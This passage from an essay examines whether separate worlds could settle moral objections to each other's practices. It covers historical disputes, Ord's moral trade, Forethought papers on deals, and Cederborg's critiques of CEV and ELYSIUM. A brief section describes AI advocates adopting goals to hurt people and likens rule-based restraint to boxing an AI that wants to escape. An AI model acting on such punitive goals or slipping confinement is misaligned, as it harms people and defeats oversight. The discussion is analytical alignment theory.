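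Mill noticed that the British tolerated polygamy among Muslims, Hindus and Chinese, but not among people who spoke English and called themselves Christians, which tells against a simple effect of distance. Americans were later just as inconsistent. In 1899 the United States agreed with the Sultan of Sulu, in the southern Philippines, to respect the religious customs of a people among whom polygamy was lawful. In January 1900 the House of Representatives refused to seat B. H. Roberts, a Mormon elected in Utah, because he had more than one wife. Nearness could explain part of this contrast, since Roberts would have sat among them, but it also suggests that people mind the sins of those who resemble them more than the sins of those who live nearby. If A consists of B's former neighbours, who share its language and perhaps its scriptures, B may go on minding them at a distance from which it would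 ignore a stranger.

### Seal products

Hunters shoot or club seals on the ice off eastern Canada, and photographs of the hunt have upset people across the Atlantic in Europe since the 1960s. In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of nearly all seal products. It exempted products of traditional Inuit hunts, products of small hunts carried out to manage fish stocks, and goods that travellers brought home for their own use.

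Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization about the European Union's ban on seal products. The organization's rules let members restrict trade where this is necessary to protect public morals, and in 2014 its Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be justified on this ground. It also found that the ban's exceptions were unfair in practice, since Greenland's Inuit benefited from them and Canada's mostly did not. The European Union tightened the exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

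The reasoning is useful because the judges had to decide what Europeans were objecting to. The WTO panel that first heard the case identified two concerns. One was about victims, because hunters killed seals inhumanely. The other was about complicity, because European consumers took part in this by helping to sustain a market for the products. Neither concern is distress at bare knowledge, although someone who holds either will probably feel some of that distress.

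The European Union's ban on seal products mainly addressed complicity. Once it took effect, a shopper in Paris could be fairly sure that she was not paying for the Canadian hunt, but she still knew that it went on, because hunters could sell to other countries. If the mere knowledge of the hunt had upset her, the ban would have given her little relief except by making the hunt smaller. This doesn't show that she was content for the rest of the hunt to continue. The European Union could close its own market but couldn't send inspectors onto Canadian ice, so the ban is only partial evidence of what Europeans wanted.

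The Inuit exception shows that Europeans were considering more than the seals, since a seal can suffer just as much when an Inuit hunter kills it. The legislators evidently thought that the hunt mattered more to Inuit communities than to commercial sealers, which is the kind of consideration Feinberg would have weighed. Commercial rivalry seems to have played only a small part, because Europe had no large sealing industry to protect.

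Canada pointed out that Europeans tolerate considerable suffering in their own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body answered that a country need not be equally strict about every similar moral concern. That may be right as trade law, but it would be worrying as a rule for separate worlds, because B could object to whichever of A's practices made the most striking pictures. The judges did not decide how far a country's moral concerns may reach beyond its borders, because neither side had argued the point.

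The lesson about complicity is encouraging for A and B, because two separate worlds that did not trade could not implicate each other in this way. Someone who wanted only to avoid being complicit would have no complaint left.

### Proposition 12

Californians have tried something similar within one country. In 2018 about 63 percent of voters approved Proposition 12, a ballot measure that sets minimum space for hens, veal calves and breeding pigs. A sow must have at least 24 square feet and be able to turn around, which rules out the narrow crates common in the industry. The measure also bans the sale in California of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in less space, wherever the farm is. The sales ban caused the trouble, because Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and the state raises almost none of it. Most of the farmers who had to change their barns lived in states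 like Iowa and Minnesota and had no vote on the measure.

The National Pork Producers Council sued, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The producers conceded that the law treated farmers in California and elsewhere alike, but argued that a state may not in practice control how people behave in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere, and that California was regulating only what its shops could sell. The producers also wanted the court to weigh their costs against the benefits to Californians. Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to do this, because the costs were financial and the benefits were moral. Calabresi and Melamed had made much the same point about moralisms fifty years earlier.

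Four justices would have sent the case back to a lower court to consider the burden on trade. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, asked whether a state could also refuse fruit picked by people who were in the country illegally, or goods from companies that paid for their employees' abortions, or from companies that did not. His worry applies to A and B. If they depend on each other's trade, each can refuse to do business unless the other changes how it lives, and the one with the larger market will usually get what it wants.

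By early 2026 California was applying the pork rules in full, but the dispute had moved to its egg rules and to Congress. The Supreme Court had turned away another challenge from pork producers in June 2025, and the federal government sued California over the egg rules the next month. In Congress, members from farm states were promoting the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from imposing such conditions on livestock raised outside their borders, and the House Agriculture Committee put a similar provision into its farm bill.

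The voters' motives were mixed, but some can be separated. The measure's text mentioned food poisoning, which would be a material effect on Californians, but the state's agriculture department later said it had not based the space requirements on evidence about food-borne illness. Protecting local business can't explain much in the case of pork, since California had hardly any pig farmers. Eggs are different because in 2010 the state had extended an earlier welfare law to eggs from elsewhere, partly so that Californian egg farmers, who already had to obey it, would not lose customers to cheaper competitors.

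That leaves concern for pigs, complicity in how people treat them, and distress at knowing about it. The official voter guide warned that prices would probably rise, so many people were apparently willing to pay something for the change. But the change could address all three concerns at once. A sow in Iowa got more room if her piglets were bound for California, the Californian who ate them had a clearer conscience, and both results might have made that Californian feel better. Sows whose piglets went to Texas could stay in their crates, which would have been acceptable to a voter who cared only about complicity but not to one who cared about pigs.

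One could tell these voters apart by asking what they would pay to free the sows that supply Texas, a question that wasn't on the ballot. Their answers would be a better guide than their votes to what they would want from a superintelligence, because if A lived in a separate world, none of the meat from A's pigs would reach these voters either.

### Quarrels that distance ended

None of these conflicts involved anything like complete separation. Congress governed Utah, and after 1869 a railway ran through it. Canada wanted European customers, and Californians were eating the pigs. In every case the objectors had some practical connection with the conduct, and much of what they said was usually about that connection. It's therefore impossible to say how strongly they would have objected if they had merely known about the conduct. These cases could lead us to overestimate how much B would mind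 a separate world.

They could also understate it, since people far from a practice can seldom do much to stop it. British critics of the Mormons did nothing because, as Mill remarked, an expedition was not convenient, and the European Union had no power over the ice. The experiments can't correct for this, because their participants couldn't stop anything either.

The historical record is also skewed, because people write about quarrels and not about their absence. We know about Dudgeon because the police came to his house, and hardly anything about neighbours who didn't mind how others lived. Suppose a thousand pairs of communities fall out over how they live and then move apart. If distance settles 95 percent of these disputes, historians will have 50 left to study, and if it settles only half, they will have 500. Someone who reads about the three most famous can't tell whether distance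 settled 95 percent of the disputes or half.

Separation does sometimes end the objection. During and after the First World War, the Canadian provinces of Manitoba and Saskatchewan fined and sometimes jailed conservative Mennonites, a German-speaking religious group, for refusing to send their children to English-language public schools. In the 1920s several thousand of them left for Mexico and Paraguay, where the governments let them run their own schools. The children presumably learned no more English there than they would have in Manitoba. But the provinces had wanted loyal, English-speaking Canadians, so they did not pursue the matter once the families had left Canada.

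The provinces' complaint was mostly about sharing a country, so the move to Mexico ended it. If they had mainly been worried about what the children were missing, they would have had as much reason to worry after the move. Roko's claim that most conflicts come from proximity may well be true of disputes like this one, and there may have been a great many of them. The conflict over Utah lasted longer, partly because the border had moved and partly because outsiders believed that there were victims. A superintelligence could prevent border changes by guaranteeing A's borders, but it would then also be protecting whatever went on inside them.

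## Whether what remains can be settled by bargaining

Some of B's members will still want A to stop its practice however far away A is, and would refuse a pill that made them forget about it. But they could offer A something in return for stopping. If A wants what they offer more than the practice, both communities can end up better off by their own standards, and neither has to admit that it was wrong.

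### Paying A to stop

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he wouldn't find it very hard to give up meat. Victoria cares about poverty, though less than about animals. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the world is better for the deal, although neither has persuaded the other.

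People can trade even if they disagree completely about one issue, as long as they agree about something else. Ord imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and the other about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

A and B could also make a simpler deal, in which B pays A's residents to give up the practice. Suppose that each of A's 1,000 residents would accept anything over 100 units of resources, and that each of B's million members would pay up to 0.2 units. If each member pays 0.15, each resident receives 150. Residents are then 50 units better off, and B's members have paid less than the end of the practice was worth to them. This could work even if separation had already ended B's distress. If seven tenths of what B would pay comes from the moral residue, B could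 still raise up to 140,000 units, and A would accept anything over 100,000. Calabresi and Melamed thought that no state could put an acceptable price on a moralism, but here the two communities can set the price themselves.

If A won't give up the practice at any price B can afford, A may still agree to soften it. B could pay A to grow its meat without animals, to keep children out of the arena, or to let in an inspector.

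Ord compares every possible deal with a default, the outcome if there is no deal, and assumes that people accept only deals they prefer to it. In the example, A carries on unless B pays. If B were entitled to have the practice stopped, A would have to pay B for permission to continue. So bargaining can't settle whether B has a claim against A, because the two must already know this, or at least act as if they did, to know who should pay.

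Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. B has to know that A has stopped, which a superintelligence could check. B also has to know that A wouldn't have stopped anyway, which is harder because people often can't say what they would have done. A has a motive to exaggerate its love of the practice, or even to take up something offensive so that B will pay it to stop. Ord imagines a man who starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to give it up. He doubts that such tricks could make moral trade do more harm than good, because people would stop making offers if they did. He may be too optimistic about B, since people who can't bear a practice will find it hard to stop making offers, and A will know that.

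### Which moral views trade well

Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025. The paper argues that if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, trade of this kind is the most likely way to reach that range. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help by finding deals nobody had thought of and by enforcing contracts that neither side could break.

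The gains are largest when two groups want different resources, as in *Stratified Utopia*, or when the same resources can serve both. If one group cares only about bliss and another about wisdom, they may be able to build a single society whose members are blissful and wise. Meat grown without animals would similarly satisfy A and B if A cares about the taste and B about the animals.

Trade does much less for people who always want more of one thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship above all but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Either would do better to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. If people mind most about the sins of those who resemble them, as the history of Mormon polygamy suggests, B's bitterest quarrels may be with the communities it has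 the least to trade with.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that a majority may have no need to trade. If all the worlds make decisions by majority vote, B's members and their allies can ban what A does, even if they care about it only slightly and A cares enormously. A bargain is worth something to A only if B can't get the same result without one.

### Objections with no price

Suppose B believes that nobody anywhere may ever do what A does. B would give everything it has to end the practice, but nothing to reduce it, so A can't win B over by scaling it back. If 10,000 worlds have the practice, persuading 9,999 of them to stop gains B nothing, and the last one can demand whatever B has left. A can't pay B to tolerate the practice either, because no amount of resources would make up for it. B may even think it wrong to pay people to stop doing evil, much as some governments refuse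 to pay ransoms.

A moral rule can be absolute without causing this problem. Ord discusses people who think there are things they themselves must never do. Such a person can't break her own rule as part of a deal, but she can pay other people to keep it. The problem arises when the rule is about everyone's conduct. It also arises on the other side if A believes its god commands the practice.

A wish for other people to suffer is hard to bargain over for a different reason. If B wants A's people to be miserable, whatever pleases A displeases B, so they have nothing to gain by bargaining. They could still make a deal if B also wanted something else, such as another galaxy, and wanted it more. But a fanatic who wants only to see heretics punished doesn't want another galaxy. He might accept a simulation of heretics who behave exactly like real ones but feel nothing. However, if he sincerely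 believes that justice requires the guilty to suffer, he will regard the simulation as a fraud.

### Getting a million people to pay

Even when A would end the practice for a price, B may fail to pay it. Each member of B is glad when the practice ends, whoever paid, but would prefer that someone else did, so each may leave the payment to others, which economists call free-riding.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that few will pay for alone. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", which is something everybody values, such as a flourishing civilisation. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't value other people's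 simulations at all. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves, and each gets 1,000 points of value. If they all switch to consensium, each gets one point from every galaxy, or a million points, which is a thousand times better.

But anyone who secretly goes back to simulating themselves gets 1,000 points from their own galaxy and 999,999 from everybody else's, a gain of 999. If enough people do this, the deal collapses. Forethought expected superintelligence to solve this with voluntary contracts, but found that this is surprisingly hard. Someone could even alter their own mind to stop caring about consensium, and then honestly decline to contribute. The article therefore favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people for the shared goods they vote for.

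It illustrates this with 10 billion people who have $10,000 each and value a dollar's worth of their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium. Spending on ordinary needs, such as food and shelter, matters a lot to them at first and then less and less. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on ordinary needs, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on consensium. With coordination, each dollar a person gives brings in a dollar from every other person, so each spends $100 on ordinary needs and $9,900 on consensium. The result depends on the shape of people's preferences, though. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income however much good it does, and coordination wouldn't change what they spend.

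Ending A's practice is a moral public good for B's members. A tax of 0.15 units on each of them would pay for the deal with A, and nobody in B could free-ride. But who votes on the tax matters, because if one government covers both communities, a majority could make A's members help pay to abolish their own way of life.

Forethought notes the related danger that people might join together to punish wrongdoers excessively, but doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is reasonable about humanity in general, but A and B want opposite things on the one subject they quarrel about.

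### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Another paper, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), discusses whether people should make some deals early. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything humans can. The paper argues that some deals work only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. This is its reply to the common view that big decisions about the future should wait until we are wiser.

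Its most important example is a deal between the United States and China. In it, each country starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of winning the race for advanced AI. The winner will get 10,000 units and the loser will be left with 1. The paper assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each country 5,000, and even a country with a 90 percent chance of winning should accept it.

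The paper's example leaves out external preferences, but they are easy to add. Suppose A and B are the rivals, and B would stop A's practice if B won. A deal to share the universe guarantees that the practice will survive, whereas the gamble gives B an even chance of ending it. On the paper's assumption about resources, B should still take the deal unless it would give up all but a 2,500th of what it had to end the practice. Many people who sincerely condemn what others do would not go nearly that far. Those who would go that far would rather gamble, even though they are uncertain of winning.

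Forethought also discusses deals that depend on how a moral question turns out. One person might agree to pay another if an AI they both trust concludes, after long reflection, that there are objective moral facts. A and B could make a similar agreement about whether the practice has victims. A would stop if the AI found that it did, and B would drop its complaint if the AI found that it didn't. This would suit people who object for the sake of a child or an animal and are open to being wrong about the facts. It wouldn't help those who object to an evil without a victim, and a devout community might not accept any AI as a judge of its faith.

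Early deals can also be foolish. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, who were poor and knew little about shares, sold theirs for next to nothing. The paper suggests letting people stake no more than, say, 10 percent of their future resources, and cancelling deals that were clearly mistaken when people made them. It also suggests restricting how people use what they gain, to prevent "what others view as major harms or wrongs". B views A's practice as a major wrong, so this restriction could give B what it wants without B having to offer A anything in return.

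Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that people who don't yet know how strong they will be tend to make fairer deals. A reader replied that the powerful have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. This would be less of a worry if a superintelligence that neither party controlled enforced the deal, but the parties would have to build it, or at least agree on it, while they were still evenly matched.

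### Threats

Instead of waiting for B to make an offer, A could threaten to double the practice unless B pays. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a woman who cares nothing for animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless a man who does care hands over his resources. Whether he pays or not, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met. The more B cares about what happens elsewhere, the easier it is to extort resources from B this way.

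Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few threats, if carried out, could undo most of the good that trade does. It may take far fewer resources to create something terrible than something equally good, and on some moral views bad things count for more than good ones. People who hold the correct moral view, if there is one, may also be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who will make them. A law against threats would help a lot, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to one, or that it would last.

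Such a law would also have to distinguish threats from offers. When A says it will continue the practice unless B pays, A is making an offer if it would have continued anyway, and a threat if it is continuing only to get the money. The law would therefore depend on what A would otherwise have done, which Ord thinks is the hardest fact to establish. A superintelligence that could read minds might be able to establish it.

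### Burning resources to stop something

In the discussion of ELYSIUM, the plan for a separate utopia for each person, Roko suggests a way for people to act on their objections without going to war. Anyone could stop a computation in somebody else's utopia by giving up resources equal to what it uses, and the system would then destroy both sets of resources. For example, if A's practice takes 10 units of computing, B can end it by giving up 10 units, and all 20 are destroyed.

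This has some advantages. B has to make a real sacrifice to interfere, so it won't do so on a whim. People who hate what happens in one utopia have a legal way to stop it, so they have less reason to attack the whole system. Since both sides lose if B interferes, Roko expects them to negotiate instead.

A and B may well negotiate, but the rule changes the default in B's favour. If B would really rather burn 10 units than let the practice continue, A does best to stop at once and keep its own 10. Under Ord's kind of deal, B would have had to compensate A for stopping, but here B gives up nothing. How much B must burn also depends on how much computing the practice needs, not on how much it means to A. A daily prayer might be at the centre of A's life and take almost no computing.

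Cederborg, the commenter who objected that this would let people destroy their enemies at little loss to themselves, gives an example. Suppose 100 people hold one unit each, and 55 of them agree about everything and need very little. They give up 45 units to match the 45 that the others hold, and the system destroys all 90. The minority now has nothing. The majority has 10 units left, about 0.18 each, and if that is enough for the lives they want, they have lost nothing they care about. They can use some of those units to make the minority suffer.

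Small groups can do the same. Ten people with modest needs could kill nine others by stopping every computation that keeps them alive. They could also go from person to person demanding that each change how they live. The ten use up none of their power to kill on those who obey, so they can carry on until nine people have chosen to die instead.

Roko answers that the system should forbid threats, as most countries forbid protection rackets, while still allowing protest that leaves both sides worse off. This would stop people who are bluffing or want to get richer. The people in Cederborg's example are not bluffing or trying to get richer, because they would rather burn their resources than leave a disobedient person alone. If they weren't allowed to make the threat, they would carry it out anyway.

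Roko also argues that if ELYSIUM protected the minority, a majority this determined would use its power to prevent anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg replies that people may do something cruel when they give up nothing by doing it, and still not care enough to fight for the chance. That seems right, and it counts in favour of protecting minorities from the start. One way would be to guarantee everyone a minimum that nobody else could burn. But A could then continue any practice that needed less than the minimum, so B could use the rule only against practices that needed more, which aren't necessarily the ones it finds most objectionable.

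### Advocates that inherit a wish to punish

Cederborg's wider criticism is about where threats like these come from. Bob, whose AI advocate created OldSteve to punish the heretic Steve, isn't cruel. He would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering, but his advocate faithfully represents all his values, including his belief that heretics deserve to suffer. Many people have shared that belief. If each of them has an advocate, ELYSIUM will contain many very clever AIs whose goals include hurting particular people.

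The rule against torture doesn't protect OldSteve, even though Cederborg assumes the system enforces it perfectly. Cederborg compares relying on such rules to locking an AI in a box. If the AI wants to get out and is cleverer than the people confining it, they can't be sure they have found every hole, and would have done better to build an AI that didn't want to leave.

Roko compares the problem to balancing the police against self-interest in any society, and would offer OldSteve the compulsory class and free ticket from Alexander's Archipelago. Cederborg answers that this wouldn't help, because OldSteve doesn't lack information. Roko's idea of settling the rules through an AI-assisted negotiation is more promising, but negotiators also need a default, and a bad one can be disastrous.

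### One chance in a hundred of Hell

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he suggests handling disagreements with a method Nick Bostrom devised for a single person torn between several moral theories. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they bargain as though one vote will be picked at random and carried out, although it won't be. This gives small groups some influence, because even a large majority would rather make concessions than risk having an opponent's vote picked.

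In Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), the parliament represents billions of people, a few of whom sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for this unless they get something better. The other delegates have to act as if such a vote might win, and they can prevent it only by agreeing to a lesser punishment. That punishment can still be appalling, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic to care about and torments them all.

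In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note that accepts the argument and gives a simpler version. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If everyone else would choose Heaven, an ordinary person's prospects under the lottery are

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent can therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating Hell, and the rest should accept, since getting nothing is still better for them. Yudkowsky called this a more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

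Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) explains why the method had seemed safe. One person can use it to weigh moral theories without much danger, because moral theories seldom call for harming one another. But people sometimes do want to hurt one another, and the lottery gives more power to those who want to do worse harm.

The obvious fixes also have faults. Without the lottery, a bloc of 51 percent that agrees about everything can do whatever it likes to everyone else, even if its members barely care about the outcome. The parliament could instead consider only options that make nobody worse off, but no such option exists among billions of people. A and B show why, since B is worse off if the practice continues and A if it stops.

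A more promising default might be for everyone to keep their own separate world if the negotiations fail. Bob would then have no chance of becoming dictator and nothing to bargain with. But his advocate would still want to punish Steve, and could create OldSteve in Bob's own world.

### A say over other people's wishes

Cederborg's remedy is to control which wishes an AI adopts. The version in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* lets an AI take account of a preference about Steve only if it "counts as concern for the well being of Steve", or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule protects everyone else. Bob's wish to see Steve punished fails both tests, so no AI would adopt it, and the fanatics in the parliament could not threaten anyone with Hell.

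The 2025 essay defends a more general principle, that everyone should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Its example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. Dave and the others agree about everything else, the others feel no more strongly about this than he does, and nobody has any views about autonomy. Cederborg argues that an AI that does what the group wants would have to change Dave, while an AI that gave him a say over wishes about himself would leave him alone. Dave's situation is very similar to A's, if A's people are all consenting adults.

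Having a say in an AI's aims doesn't guarantee that Dave will get what he wants. If everyone controlled everything they cared about, Dave and his critics would both have to control his knuckles, which is impossible. Influence over the AI's aims avoids this contradiction because it isn't control over results. The remedy is also milder than leaving all external preferences out of a social sum, since kind wishes for others still count.

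Asking whether A would approve might even help to distinguish offers from threats. A would presumably approve if B's AI adopted B's wish to pay A to stop, because A could say no. A would be unlikely to approve if the AI adopted a wish to ruin A for disobeying.

Roko replied that people would fight more over the preferences of a single AI than over separate places of their own. But in a plan like ELYSIUM, the advocates already have preferences about other people, and the only question is who gets a say in those preferences. Cederborg's remedy would protect Steve from Bob's advocate, as Roko wanted the cosmic block to do, but without erasing anybody's memories. Neither the remedy nor the block deals very well with Roko's hard case, in which an advocate satisfies a general wish to hurt people by creating new people to hurt.

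### What happens to concern for victims

If each person has a say over preferences about them, B's concern for victims in A might be excluded. Suppose a man in A beats his daughter, and B wants him to stop. B's wish is partly about the girl, and because it shows concern for her well-being, an AI may adopt it whatever she says. But the wish is also about the man, who doesn't approve of it. If his disapproval were enough to exclude it, the remedy would protect child abusers. It would be more sensible to count the concern for the girl and treat restraining her father as a way of acting on it. Cederborg's wording doesn't settle this, but Cederborg offers the remedy as one requirement of a safe design, not as a complete design.

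Yudkowsky hoped that even a small number of people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from it once a superintelligence existed. Cederborg's rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI is collecting, so a vegetarian's wish about pigs could count in full if the AI treats it as being about pigs, but meat eaters can block it if the AI treats it as being about them.

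A believer could argue in the same way that the wish to stop A from burning scripture is about a book. Counting wishes about both animals and books would remove much of A's protection, while counting neither would leave the animals unprotected. To count only one, the AI would need a view about which of them can be wronged, and A and B may disagree about that too.

The allowance for kindness can also permit meddling. Robert George would ban vice partly for the good of people who indulge in it, inquisitors said they were trying to save heretics' souls, and Dave's critics could say they were worried about his joints. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of concern for well-being would rule out punishments like those in the parliament example. Such a reading would surely rule out torment, but not a ban on pornography.

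Giving people a veto over kind wishes as well would keep out George and the critics. It would also let a girl who had learned from birth to fear outsiders turn away people who came to help her. OldSteve would veto his own rescue because he believes it is his duty to exist. A servant whom A had designed to enjoy obeying would also refuse rescue, so the AI would have to consider how the servant came to feel that way before accepting the refusal.
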